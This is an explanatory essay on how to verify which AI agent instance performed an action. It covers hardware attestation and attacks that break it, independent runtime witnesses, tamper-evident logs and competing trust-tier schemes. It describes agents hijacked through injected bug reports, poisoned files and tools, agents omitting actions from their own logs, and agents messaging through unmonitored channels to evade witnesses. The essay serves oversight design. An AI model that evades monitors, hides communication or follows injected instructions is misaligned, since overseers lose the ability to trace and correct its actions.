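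The hardware can support the claim that the key belongs to a certain build, but the key still doesn't show that the instance belongs to the company. If somebody steals the harness and its configuration files, they can rent a machine with a genuine TEE and start a fifty-first copy. That copy would have the right measurement, a valid quote and a key that had never left the hardware. The company therefore has to tell the registry which keys belong to its instances and which key belongs to instance 17, because only the company knows which task it assigned to that process.

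### When the TEE itself fails

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these sometimes included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers built their equipment for less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated that it would cost about $170,000. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack requires physical access to the machine. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel.

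Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a quote containing any measurement. The registry would receive a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected hash from a machine running something else. The researchers demonstrated a version of this on Nvidia's graphics chips by running work outside the protected area while passing the attestation check. Two attacks published weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, had already undermined TEEs on servers with an older type of memory.

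The chip makers don't regard this as an ordinary defect. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. Intel also published an advisory.

Other weaknesses could be exploited without special equipment. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2025 Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, so an attacker could load a malicious version. A vendor can usually fix such flaws with an update, and a verifier can then refuse quotes from machines without it. That precaution doesn't help against TEE.fail, which extracted keys from fully updated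 machines too.

The location of the machine therefore affects how far its quote can be trusted. If the company keeps its servers in its own building, it has physical access to the hardware, and the registry hoped not to depend on the company's word. If the servers are in a public cloud, the provider's staff can reach them but the company's can't. Jin and colleagues explicitly trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

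If a verifier accepts every genuine chip of a certain type, an attacker who steals a key from one badly guarded machine anywhere in the world could use it to attest a false instance 17. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only chips that the cloud provider has listed as being in its own data centres. The provider would then have to disclose more about its machines, and the registry would be relying on the provider's physical security as well as the chip maker's design.

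## Runtime-witnessed identity: an observer vouches for what the instance does

A genuine attestation quote can show which build of instance 17 started at 9 a.m. If the instance follows a hidden instruction in a bug report at 2 p.m. and sends correctly signed malware to the registry, the quote is still valid.

To catch this, a witness has to observe the instance after it starts. The witness has to meet three conditions:

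1. The agent can't change the witness, its records or its key.
2. The witness observes the instance during the run, instead of piecing the run together afterwards.
3. The signed record ties each action to one instance.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Outside the agent's control? | Observes during the run? | Ties actions to one instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | No | Yes | Only on the agent's word |
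| The harness's log | Only if the agent can't alter the harness or use its key | Yes | Yes, if the harness labels each instance correctly |
| A network gateway | Yes | Yes, for traffic that passes through it | Only if each instance has its own credential |
| An operating-system monitor | Yes, unless the agent gains administrator rights | Yes | Yes, if each instance has its own process |
| A second AI agent | Doubtful, because the text it reads can steer it | Only if it watches live | Only if something else identifies the instance |

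Signing an agent's own log doesn't show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who has nothing else can't tell whether every email had approval. Signatures and hash chains protect only the entries that the agent wrote. If the list of approvals is complete, one authenticated email without an approval is enough to establish a violation, but ruling out violations requires independent evidence covering every email. Zhao's proof also assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, an assumption that favors the agent.

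The harness is ordinary code, so it won't follow instructions planted in a bug report. But a coding agent runs commands, often on the same machine, and may be able to edit the harness's files or use its key. Zhao cites the preprint *Hearsay*, which tested a hash chain over a harness's log of itself. The chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

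A network gateway is harder for the agent to interfere with, but it often fails the third condition. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record can't show which happened because it identifies only the shared account. The gateway would have to record which client sent each message, and identify the client from the connection instead of a forwarded header, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* advises. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they happen, requires the record to name the specific agent instance as well as the service account, the session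 and the human principal.

A gateway also can't observe what happens on the machine. If instance 17 edits a file and runs a test, nothing passes through the gateway until it uploads the result. An operating-system monitor covers these local actions. It can record which process opened a file, started a program or connected to an address. The company gives each instance its own process, so the records also show which instance acted. However, they show less about what the actions mean. They may show that process 17 sent 40 kilobytes to the registry over an encrypted connection, but not which package it sent.

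A second AI agent acting as the witness could read and interpret all these records, but their content could also steer it. If instance 18 watches instance 17, it reads the same bug report and may obey the same order. Sardianos and colleagues exclude agents from the role and require that the content a witness records can't steer it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats an audit agent's finding as one more claim that needs its own evidence. A second agent can still help people read a record that something else has made.

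### The receiving service as a witness

The registry can witness one action itself, the upload, because it is the recipient. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello that also uses the recipient of an action as its witness. Each service that an agent calls uses its own key to sign a receipt, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Neither a hijacked agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, because they don't have the services' keys.

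The service has to know which key to encrypt with, and it can't trust the agent to name the right one. In Sello, the agent's authorisation token contains the owner's public key under the token issuer's signature, so an attacker who substitutes another key invalidates the token. To reconstruct a day's activity, the owner hashes the token, retrieves the receipts with that hash from the log, and decrypts them.

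Sello identifies an agent by its token, so the company would have to give each of its 50 instances a separate token to meet the third condition. The protocol also helps the owner more than the registry, which already knows what it received. A receipt from the service that ran the tests might be useful to the registry, but only the owner can decrypt it and pass it on.

Valid receipts don't show that none are missing. If the log holds 20 receipts and its operator returns 10, all 10 will pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, that owners could download the whole log and search it themselves, or that services could send each receipt to several logs. The first version of Sello provides none of these. It also depends on services choosing to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

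### HANSARD's five points of observation

HANSARD, the architecture that Sardianos and colleagues propose, starts from the assumption that the suspects produce the record. It therefore places witnesses at five points in the ordinary course of an agent's work:

| Witness point | What instance 17 might be doing there |
|---|---|
| Model call | Sending the text of a bug report to the model |
| Tool call | Running tests, or uploading a package |
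| Message to another agent | Asking instance 18 for a review |
| Memory write | Saving "version 2.3.1 is ready to publish" for later |
| Delegation | Handing the release notes to a subagent |

The witnesses keep their keys in TEEs, so their records depend on the hardware protections that TEE.fail defeated. Each witness numbers its entries separately for each channel and chains them with hashes. It also frequently publishes a short digest of its records in an append-only public log, so nobody can later replace the records without detection.

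Witnesses label incoming text by its origin, and agents can't change the labels. Suppose instance 17 reads a stranger's bug report and saves "version 2.3.1 is ready to publish" to its memory without a recorded check. The next process to read that memory may treat it as the company's own information. The witness at the memory write can raise an alarm when the text is saved, before the company's other agents rely on it.

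Before the system starts, its deployer signs and publishes a readiness profile, which lists the channels the witnesses cover and the known channels they don't. An investigator can then tell evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

### A record with entry 3 missing

Suppose the witness for instance 17's tool calls produced this record. The times and the shortened hashes are invented.

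| Entry | Time | Tool call | Hash of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Run the test suite | None |
| 2 | 14:06:41 | Open bug report 812 | 5c1e |
| 4 | 14:09:03 | Upload version 2.3.1 to the registry | a94f |

The numbers jump from 2 to 4. The investigator also hashes entry 2 and gets 7d20, but entry 4 contains a94f, so entry 4 must have followed a different entry. Renumbering entry 4 as 3 wouldn't hide the gap, because the change would invalidate the witness's signature.

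The gap shows that instance 17 made another tool call between opening the bug report and uploading the package, but not what the call was. If somebody later produces an entry 3, its hash must be a94f, so they can't substitute a different entry. HANSARD can flag the gap as soon as entry 4 arrives and hold the upload until a person approves it.

A missing approval record may have an innocent explanation. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a firm loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage. Zhao reports the loss as a record-keeping failure and leaves open whether approval was given, because the lost records may have included one.

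If entry 4 had disappeared instead of entry 3, the record would end at 3 with no gap in the numbers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that anyone who holds a later record, or a signed statement of where the chain ended, can detect a removed record. Numbering also can't reveal an action that the witness never numbered. Someone with the witness's key could rewrite the whole chain as entries 1 to 3 and sign it again, although the new chain wouldn't match a digest that the witness had already published.

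A list of expected events can expose some entries that nobody ever wrote. Brömme measures coverage as

C = M / N

where N is the number of events that the rules require and M is the number of those that have a validated record. If the company's release procedure requires a test run, two reviews, an approval and an upload, and the investigator finds records of four of these, C is 0.8. N has to come from the procedure. An investigator who counted only the events in the log would get 4 out of 4 and miss the problem. Full coverage still doesn't rule out an extra action that the procedure never mentioned.

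### From a record to a cause

Sardianos and colleagues grade findings by the evidence behind them:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account of which events went together | A hypothesis |
| E1 | One witness's sealed record, with proof that no entry is altered or missing | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus replays in which removing an event changes the outcome | A claim about the cause |
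| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separate trust domains, such as different organisations | A claim that names the responsible party |

On a strict reading, the record for instance 17 supports only an E0 finding until someone recovers entry 3. If the deployer had no sealed recording in place before the incident, every finding stays at E0, no matter how thorough the later investigation is.

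In a replay, investigators rerun the agents many times with the recorded model settings and tool responses, but suppress one event or agent to see how often the harm still occurs. But suppose instances 17 and 23 are copies that both received the malicious order, and either would have uploaded the file if the other hadn't. Suppressing only one doesn't prevent the upload, so each appears blameless. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering.

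To make it visible, they compare the effect of suppressing everyone with the effects of suppressing one agent at a time. Let v(S) be the drop in the probability of harm when investigators suppress the agents in set S, and let A be the set of all the agents. Then

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

where the sum runs over the individual agents. For interchangeable instances 17 and 23, suppressing both prevents the harm and suppressing either alone does nothing, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. If instance 17 wrote the file and only instance 23 could upload it, suppressing either would have prevented the harm, and ρ = (1 − 1 − 1) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 tells investigators that the harm came from the combination, so they shouldn't clear each agent in turn.

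Nobody has calibrated this index on real incidents. A company that runs spare instances for reliability may also look as if it is laundering responsibility, because its agents are interchangeable. Replay has a further problem when a provider changes the model behind its interface without notice. Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold the E2 tier. They haven't built HANSARD, so no results show how often investigators could reach E2 in practice.

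### AIREP's "Witnessed" class and the problem of two keys

*AIREP*, an experimental protocol for records of AI decisions, deals with the case in which the last entries disappear. A record enters its "Witnessed" class if it meets all of these conditions:

- The record has the right structure and its hashes are consistent.
- The signature comes from a producer's key that the verifier has accepted, and nobody has revoked that key.
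- A witness has signed the end of the chain. The signed statement gives the chain's identity, the last entry's number and digest, the chain's length, and the time.
- The statement is recent enough under the verifier's rules, and the supplied chain matches it.
- The witness is independent of the producer.

The witness could meet all of these conditions without observing the agent. It might receive only a digest and a number from the harness every minute. Its signature would show that the chain had four entries at 14:10, so nobody could later present a chain that stopped at three. But the witness would still have signed the end of the chain if the harness had written a false entry at 14:09. *AIREP* states that none of its classes establishes that a reported event happened. A "Witnessed" record from this protocol may therefore fail the second condition set out above for a witness.

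Independence requires two identities that the verifier has accepted, two different public keys, and an explicit decision by the verifier that this witness is independent of this producer. Different keys aren't enough, because one administrator could sign the record with one key and the end of the chain with another. The registry has to learn who controls each key from a source other than the cryptography, such as a contract with an auditing firm. If the registry hasn't decided that the witness is independent, the protocol leaves the record in its lower "Authenticated" class and names the check it couldn't perform.

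A separate organisation can be dishonest too. It could sign one chain for the registry and a conflicting chain for an auditor, and both signatures would be valid. The registry and the auditor would discover the conflict only by comparing their chains, directly or through a public log.

### Which evidence can show what an agent did

A trustworthy record can still contain evidence that doesn't support the conclusion somebody draws from it. Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, sets out rules for this in a specification for evaluating agents, which his company created and maintains. A piece of evidence can witness an agent's behaviour only if it passes four tests:

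1. Its type can prove behaviour, as a tool-call receipt or a change in a system's state can.
2. Its source may act as a witness. The agent's tool calls and a human review qualify, for example.
3. The type and source fit together.
4. If the source is a tool's result, the claim also cites the call that produced it.

User input, retrieved documents and policy texts never qualify as evidence of what an instance did. Bug report 812 can therefore show that somebody attempted an attack, but not that instance 17 followed it. To show that instance 17 followed it, an investigator needs something the instance did, such as the upload. Under the rule about tool results, a message reading "version 2.3.1 published" doesn't show that instance 17 published it, unless the record also contains its request to publish.

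The specification covers 110 combinations of evidence type and source. Only 14 can be used to witness behaviour, and three of those work only if the record includes the tool call.

An AI jury's verdict, even a unanimous one, doesn't qualify either. Bousetouane reserves the label "proven" for claims decided by fixed code or a person and supported by at least one piece of qualifying evidence. An AI jury can send an agent for human review but can't block its release by itself. This limit seems sensible, especially for a jury made up of copies of one model. The drawback is that some failures, such as an invented medical fact, may need a person's judgement because fixed code can't assess them.

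These rules classify the contents of a record without checking who made it. If a harness invents a tool call and its result, the pair will pass all four tests. Bousetouane says that his verification can't show that the records came from a real run.

### AEGIS and the hijacked authorised agent

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies hijacked authorised agents on shared scientific computing clusters. These agents have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. Agents from several projects may read the same storage, and each agent can reach all of its user's projects. A hijacked agent can also smuggle data out inside encrypted requests to its model provider, which the cluster has to allow.

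The AEGIS system starts with a profile of what the task requires. The profile specifies which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much data it may move, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and binds it to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

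On each machine, a small program in the kernel observes six kinds of system call: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network, sending data and starting programs. Every second, a daemon signs what the program has collected and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another, and can report a possible hidden channel if one writes a file that another reads soon afterwards. Depending on the severity, AEGIS then slows the job, cuts off its file access, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

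Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation, but it meets the conditions for witnessing if the kernel is sound and each job runs one instance. They tried four attacks on a real machine, three times each, and ran the same four kinds of attack in a scripted test:

| Attack | How it works | Data sent before detection (median, real machine) | Data sent in the scripted test |
|---|---|---|---|
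| Poisoned file | Shared project data contains hidden instructions | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | 50 bytes | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns instructions along with its result | 519 bytes | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent leaves data for another to send out | 503 bytes | 521 bytes |

AEGIS detected all the attacks, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. That delay follows from the test's design, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay was five seconds.

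The last two columns are nearly the same, which suggests that most or all of the stolen data had left before the alarm. Li and colleagues say that AEGIS detects and contains violations but doesn't prevent the first one. Half a second is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset but too slow to protect a private signing key, which can be as short as 32 bytes.

### How far the results generalise

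Li and colleagues report that AEGIS detected all four attacks when it used signatures, which here are patterns of wording found in known attacks, not cryptographic signatures. Without them, it detected three and missed the compromised tool.

Removing the limits on data volume, the detection of sensitive files, or the comparison between agents also made AEGIS miss one attack, so that result doesn't show that the patterns matter more than these other checks. A policy that only listed permitted file paths caught none of the four attacks. On the real machine, the compromised tool also broke rules about files and data transfer, so the patterns may not have been necessary there.

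Four attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate. The same researchers chose the attacks and built the defence, so the four aren't a random sample of real attacks. Even if they were, a system that catches only 47% of attacks would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Running each attack three times shows that AEGIS behaves consistently, but doesn't test it on other attacks. The results show that AEGIS can catch these violations when the profile forbids them, but not how well it would do against an attacker who has studied the profile.

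The same caution applies to the false-alarm result. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. If those actions were independent and typical, the result would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 7% per action. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 legitimate actions a day would set off about 70 false alarms.

Instance 17 is a harder case than any of the four attacks because publishing is part of its task. The malicious upload would use a permitted tool to send a file from a permitted folder to a permitted address, so AEGIS would probably not flag it. Li and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as strong as the profile.

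A tighter limit could name the exact file. *AIREP* compares a digest of the authorised action with a digest of the action the agent carried out. The digests would differ if a maintainer approved one file and instance 17 uploaded another, but they would match if the approved file already contained the malicious code.

### Unwatched channels and dishonest witnesses

A witness records only what passes through it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used a software package server as a message board, and a witness placed on the official channel between agents would not have recorded those messages. A witness for tool calls might have recorded the requests, but only as visits to a package server. Sardianos and colleagues accept that the record is complete only for the channels that witnesses cover, and that agents could hide messages inside ordinary text.

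The company can narrow the gap by blocking every route that bypasses the witnesses. It can also compare a witness's records with the recipient's. If the registry lists four uploads from instance 17 and the witness lists three, either one upload bypassed the witness or the witness failed to record it. This works only when the action reaches someone who keeps records. Figuera concedes that an agent which avoids participating services leaves no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing.

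A dishonest witness can sign false records, and they will still verify. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, acknowledges that anyone with the signing key can produce a valid record. According to Sardianos and colleagues, nobody can defeat a colluding recorder inside a single trust domain. If the witnesses are in separate organisations, their records can reveal a contradiction, since the company can't alter the registry's record of an upload. If all the witnesses collude, their false records may agree.

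The company's own witness still helps protect the company from a hijacked instance, but it gives the registry much less protection from the company.

### Privacy and cost

A full record of a coding agent's work could include private source code, customers' data and whatever people typed to it. HANSARD publishes only digests and discloses the content under legal process. An organisation can also keep the digests for years and delete the content sooner. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed. Once the content is deleted, a digest can still authenticate a copy that someone else kept, but nobody can recover the content from the digest.

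Digests can leak information as well. In the record for instance 17, entry 4 contains the hash of the missing entry 3, a94f. If an entry consists only of a number, a time to the second, a command and the previous hash, anyone with the record can try every likely command with each of about 140 possible times until one combination produces that hash. An investigator could recover the missing command this way, but so could a snoop. *AIREP* warns of such guessing, which a random value in each entry would prevent. Sello encrypts the contents of its receipts, but anybody can see which service signed each one, and anyone who holds an agent's token can find all of that agent's receipts.

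The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check one, and each receipt takes up 467 bytes. If the company's 50 instances each made 1,000 calls a day, creating the receipts would take about 23 seconds of computing time a day, and storing them would take 23 megabytes. These figures leave out the time to submit receipts to a public log, which can happen after the service has answered the agent.

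Observation inside the operating system can add more overhead. In stress tests of AEGIS that repeated one kind of system call continuously, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer. Li and colleagues regard these figures as upper bounds. The central verifier used about 0.04% of the processor at the default setting. A coding agent that runs large test suites opens many files, so it may be slowed more than an agent that mostly waits for a model. There are no measurements for HANSARD, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether the overhead of all five points of observation would be acceptable to an operator at full load.

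### Knowing the act without knowing the purpose

The record shows that instance 17 opened bug report 812 and uploaded the package less than two and a half minutes later. It doesn't show that the report caused the upload. *NovaFabric* likewise says its records cover what an agent and its tools observably did, but not what the model "thought".

Asking the instance for its reasons doesn't solve this, because a model's explanation may not match what influenced it. HANSARD records these explanations but doesn't count them as evidence of a cause. Replaying the run with and without the bug report gives better evidence. If the instance uploads the malicious file in 19 of 20 replays with the report and in none of 20 without it, the report almost certainly caused the uploads.

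Replay can't be used on the people involved. Zhao distinguishes a click on "confirm" in an agent's chat window from an approval that an authorisation server has recorded for a particular action. The server's record is much stronger because it can show that a signed-in maintainer approved the exact file before the upload, but neither record shows whether the maintainer had read the code.

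## Whether the three strengths form one scale

The three kinds of proof look like the steps of a ladder, with the agent's own word at the bottom, a platform's attestation in the middle and a witness at the top. If that order held, the package registry could write a rule such as "attested or better" and accept any proof from that step upwards. The order rests on three assumptions:

1. All the proofs support the same claim, so that one can support it better than another.
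2. A higher proof establishes everything that a lower one does.
3. The party behind a higher proof is at least as independent of the company as the party behind a lower one.

The third assumption fails whenever the company runs the witness itself but rents a TEE from a cloud provider. The registry then has more reason to trust the TEE's quote than the witness's report, because the company could forge the report more easily. The first two assumptions fail even when every party is honest.

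### A gateway and a TEE

Suppose all of instance 17's outgoing calls pass through a gateway that an outside firm runs. The instance has its own key, and the gateway signs a record of every call made with that key, so the gateway meets all the conditions for a witness. The company runs the model on its own server and later replaces it with a cheaper model. The new model uses the same harness and key and makes the same kinds of call, so the gateway's record is as complete as before but doesn't show the change.

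Suppose instance 18 runs with its harness and model both inside a TEE, and has no witness. Its quote shows which code and model the TEE loaded, but the measurements in the quote would stay the same if the instance later followed an instruction hidden in a bug report and uploaded malware.

The gateway can establish the calls and their times, while the TEE can establish the build. Each can establish facts that the other cannot, so neither proof is better than the other, though both are better than an unsupported statement. The order is therefore partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked.

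A speaker at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) similarly distinguished audit logs, which cover recorded actions, from hardware attestation, which covers the code, and said an operator needs both.

The stronger proofs also do not make the company's own statement redundant, because the registry still needs the company to say which task it gave to instance 17.

### Making the order true by definition

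A scheme can make the three strengths form one scale by requiring each stronger proof to include the weaker one. *AIREP* does this with its own classes. A record can be "Witnessed" only if it qualifies as "Authenticated", and "Authenticated" only if it qualifies as "Core".

An instance may have neither attestation nor a witness, attestation alone, a witness alone, or both. The same kind of ladder, applied to identity, has no step for a witness alone. Instance 17 has an excellent gateway but no attestation, so it lands on the bottom step with an agent that has only typed its name.

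If the registry never refuses an agent for offering extra proof, it can choose among six rules: accept everyone, accept either proof, require attestation, require a witness, require both, or refuse everyone. The ladder can express only four of these, because it has no step for "require a witness" or "accept either proof".

The two proofs also have to concern the same instance, which the rule "witnessed requires attested" doesn't ensure by itself. A registry with a quote for instance 18 and a gateway record for instance 17 has one proof of each kind but can't determine which build made the recorded calls. To link the proofs, the TEE puts the instance's public key into the quote, and the gateway records that the same key opened the connection. The registry can then conclude that the process with this key loaded the attested build and uploaded the recorded file.

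Ganesan's Agent Authenticator comes close to supplying a single scale. The daemon that holds an agent's attested key also writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request, so it observes every action that needs a credential. It can't observe a file edit, which doesn't need a credential. If the harness reports the edit, the daemon labels the entry "runtime-reported". But the assurance levels, AL0 to AL3, grade only how well the key and the code are protected. A service that receives "AL2" has to check the records separately to find out what the agent did.

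### What published schemes rank

No published scheme appears to use the names asserted, attested and runtime-witnessed together. The schemes that have levels base them on quite different things. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), written for a proposed protocol for agents' requests, sorts agents by how a registration authority checked them. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sorts them by the hardware that holds their keys. *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (Microsoft, 2026), a draft specification for networks of agents, sorts them by a behaviour score.

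Hood's and Drake's documents are individual internet drafts. Anyone may submit one, and submission doesn't imply that the IETF endorses it.

| Scheme and status | What each level requires, lowest first | What it identifies | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGTP (Hood), a proposal | Tier 3: no check, for testing only. Tier 2: an organisation's unproved claim. Tier 1: control of a web domain, an entry in a public log, or domain control plus a blockchain signature | A registered agent and, on the domain paths, its operator | At registration |
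| Agent Identity Registry (Drake), a proposal | Declared: a software key. Virtual: a virtual TPM. Enclave: a secure enclave. Portable: a smart card or USB key. Sovereign: a TPM in the machine | The device that holds the agent's key | At enrolment and at each later attestation |
| AgentMesh (Microsoft), a draft specification | A behaviour score of at least 0, 300, 500, 700 or 900 | The past conduct recorded under an agent's ID | At each update of the score |
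| Agent Authenticator (Ganesan), a design not fully built | AL0 to AL3: better protection for the key and, at AL3, for the code | One agent's key at one service, plus the build at AL3 | At registration and at each authentication |
| *AIREP*, an experimental protocol | Core: a consistent record. Authenticated: an accepted signer. Witnessed: an independent signature on the end of the chain | The signer of a record about one decision | When somebody verifies the record |

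Of these, the Agent Authenticator comes closest to identifying a running instance, because in the cloud it issues a new credential for each task. Drake's basic rule allows one identity per hardware device. If the company ran its 50 instances on five machines, their TPMs would support only five identities. The company would have to let ten instances share each identity, buy USB keys, or accept a lower tier for the other 45.

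The two hardware schemes rank hardware differently. Drake ranks a TPM first and an enclave such as Intel SGX third, because the scheme aims to make fake identities expensive and each TPM is a separate device that its maker can vouch for. Ganesan ranks TEEs above TPMs because a TEE protects the agent's code as well as its key. Both orders suit their purpose, but an agent that moves from a TPM to a TEE rises in Ganesan's ranking and falls in Drake's.

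A single tier can also hold proofs of different facts. Hood treats the three routes to Tier 1 as equally strong. Proving control of a domain connects an agent to the domain's owner. An entry in a public log lets others check that a registration exists and that nobody has quietly altered it, but the applicant need not control a domain. The log isn't the only evidence, because every Tier 1 agent also needs a software package with a valid certificate chain. Hood records which route an agent used in a separate field.

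A label can also be out of date. In Drake's scheme, an agent's registry entry shows the highest tier any of its active devices has reached, while its token shows the tier of the device it used most recently. An agent that enrolled with a TPM and now signs with a software key would still be listed as "sovereign", so the registry should use the tier in the token.

AGTP servers can announce an agent's tier in a response header. If the agent's identity document states a tier, Hood's draft requires the server to use that value even when the registration record contains a different one. A service that checks only the header is therefore relying on an assertion that the agent is verified.

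### Classes of evidence without a single order

Some designers have given up the single ladder. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a system for deciding whether an agent has done what somebody engaged it to do, and whether to release the payment. They grade evidence about actions rather than identity credentials, in six classes:

SELF ≤ SIGN ≤ {WIT, REC} ≤ ATT ≤ PROOF

SELF is the agent's unsigned account, and SIGN is the same account signed by the agent. WIT is a signed statement from a third party that was present. REC is a receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result. ATT is an attestation from a TEE or a similarly protected environment, and PROOF is a cryptographic proof that the work is correct. The braces around WIT and REC mean that the order does not rank them against each other, because a witness reports having observed an event, while a receipt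 shows that a system processed a transaction.

Attestation ranks above a witness here, the reverse of the ladder at the start of this section, partly because of what the TEE attests. One of the paper's examples is a test log produced inside a TEE, which is itself a record of actions. An attestation quote that covered only the loaded code would be a poor substitute for a witness to the upload. The contract between the parties can guard against that substitution because it lists the specific evidence required as well as the lowest acceptable class.

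Setting a minimum class is awkward when two classes have no order. RAILS uses several verifiers (programs or people who judge the evidence) and ignores any verifier that relied on an item not ranked at or above the minimum. If the minimum is REC, RAILS counts a verifier that relied only on a receipt but ignores one that also relied on a witness's statement, even though it consulted more evidence, because WIT isn't ranked at or above REC. A registry that accepts either kind could lower the minimum to SIGN, but that would also admit the agent's own signed account. A separate rule requiring "a witness or a receipt" would work better.

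RAILS also grades evidence by the weakest step in its history. If a TEE produces an attested log and the agent passes on its own summary of that log, the summary is graded only SELF. By the same reasoning, the tier in an AGTP header is no stronger than an assertion by the server that sent it, however thorough the original registration was.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that no payment instruction can rest on evidence below the minimum class. As they acknowledge, the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, and it assumes that verifiers honestly report which evidence they used.

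### A portfolio in place of a level

MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, takes the idea further by dropping the order. xChk is a login service through which people collect separate proofs, such as a government ID check, a company login and a passkey. When someone logs in to a website, xChk sends the proofs they have chosen to disclose. It may also report whether the proofs meet the website's stated policy, but the website makes the decision. In MacGuire's notation, each relying party, such as the website, has a function from sets of proofs to "accept" or "reject". It can therefore require both an ID check and a passkey, a combination that a single level might not express.

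xChk can also compute an advisory trust score, but MacGuire documents no relying party that decides on the score alone. The evidence from practice is thin in any case, since the paper documents one outside website that uses the service. The portfolios in login tokens also cover only people. Agents connect to xChk with API keys, so the agents themselves have the plainest credential in the system.

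The approach could still suit agents. The registry might require instance 17 to have the company's certificate and a maintainer's grant, plus either a TEE quote or a record from an independent gateway. If the registry considers five kinds of proof, and extra proof never counts against an agent, it can choose among 7,581 rules, compared with seven if the same proofs form a ladder in which each step requires all those below it.

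Few registries want to choose among 7,581 options. To use a portfolio well, a registry has to know how far to trust each chip maker's quote, which gateways are independent and how recent each proof should be. With levels, someone else makes those judgments once, and an engineer can apply a rule as short as Ganesan's "AL2 and human approval" without knowing how a TPM works.

Levels are also easier to compare across a long list of agents, but they don't show why an agent's level is low. A check may have failed, the agent may have withheld a proof, or the relying party may have lacked the means to run the check. *AIREP* reports a failed check separately from one that the verifier couldn't carry out. The registry should respond to these differently, perhaps by blocking instance 17 if a check failed and asking for the missing evidence if the check couldn't be carried out.

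A reasonable compromise is to use a short scale for each question instead of a single scale. One label could grade how well the instance's key and code are protected, and another could grade who observed its actions. NIST's levels for people are a precedent, since they grade how someone's identity is checked separately from how they log in. The labels can come with the underlying evidence for relying parties that know how to use it.

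### Good records and weak identities

A reputation score describes how an agent has behaved, so it doesn't belong on any of these scales. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps identity and reliability in separate documents. An identity credential covers who is acting and with what authority, and a reliability profile makes a limited claim about how dependable the agent is. Drake compares the identity registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves others to monitor behaviour, so that the issuer doesn't become a surveillance system.

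In Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent, whose identity the authority has verified thoroughly, can have a trust score of 0.30 out of 1 because it has behaved badly since. A Tier 2 agent, whose identity rests only on an organisation's unproved claim, can score 0.85 because it has a good history. That history doesn't make up for the missing check, so without a further certificate, a Tier 2 agent is allowed to do little more than query documents and knowledge bases, whatever its score.

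The separation is less clean within the score itself. Hood's list of possible inputs includes the strength of the identity check and of any attestation, as well as behaviour, reputation among other agents and compliance. A middling score could therefore belong to a well-identified agent with a poor record or to a weakly identified one with a good record. Issuers should publish the inputs, but the draft doesn't require it.

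The score can also be much more recent than the identity check. Hood recommends that a service handling purchases accept only scores computed in the last 30 seconds. The identity check happens once, at registration, and the draft defers the question of what to do when an organisation loses control of its domain. A service could therefore receive a fresh score for an agent whose proof of identity lapsed months ago.

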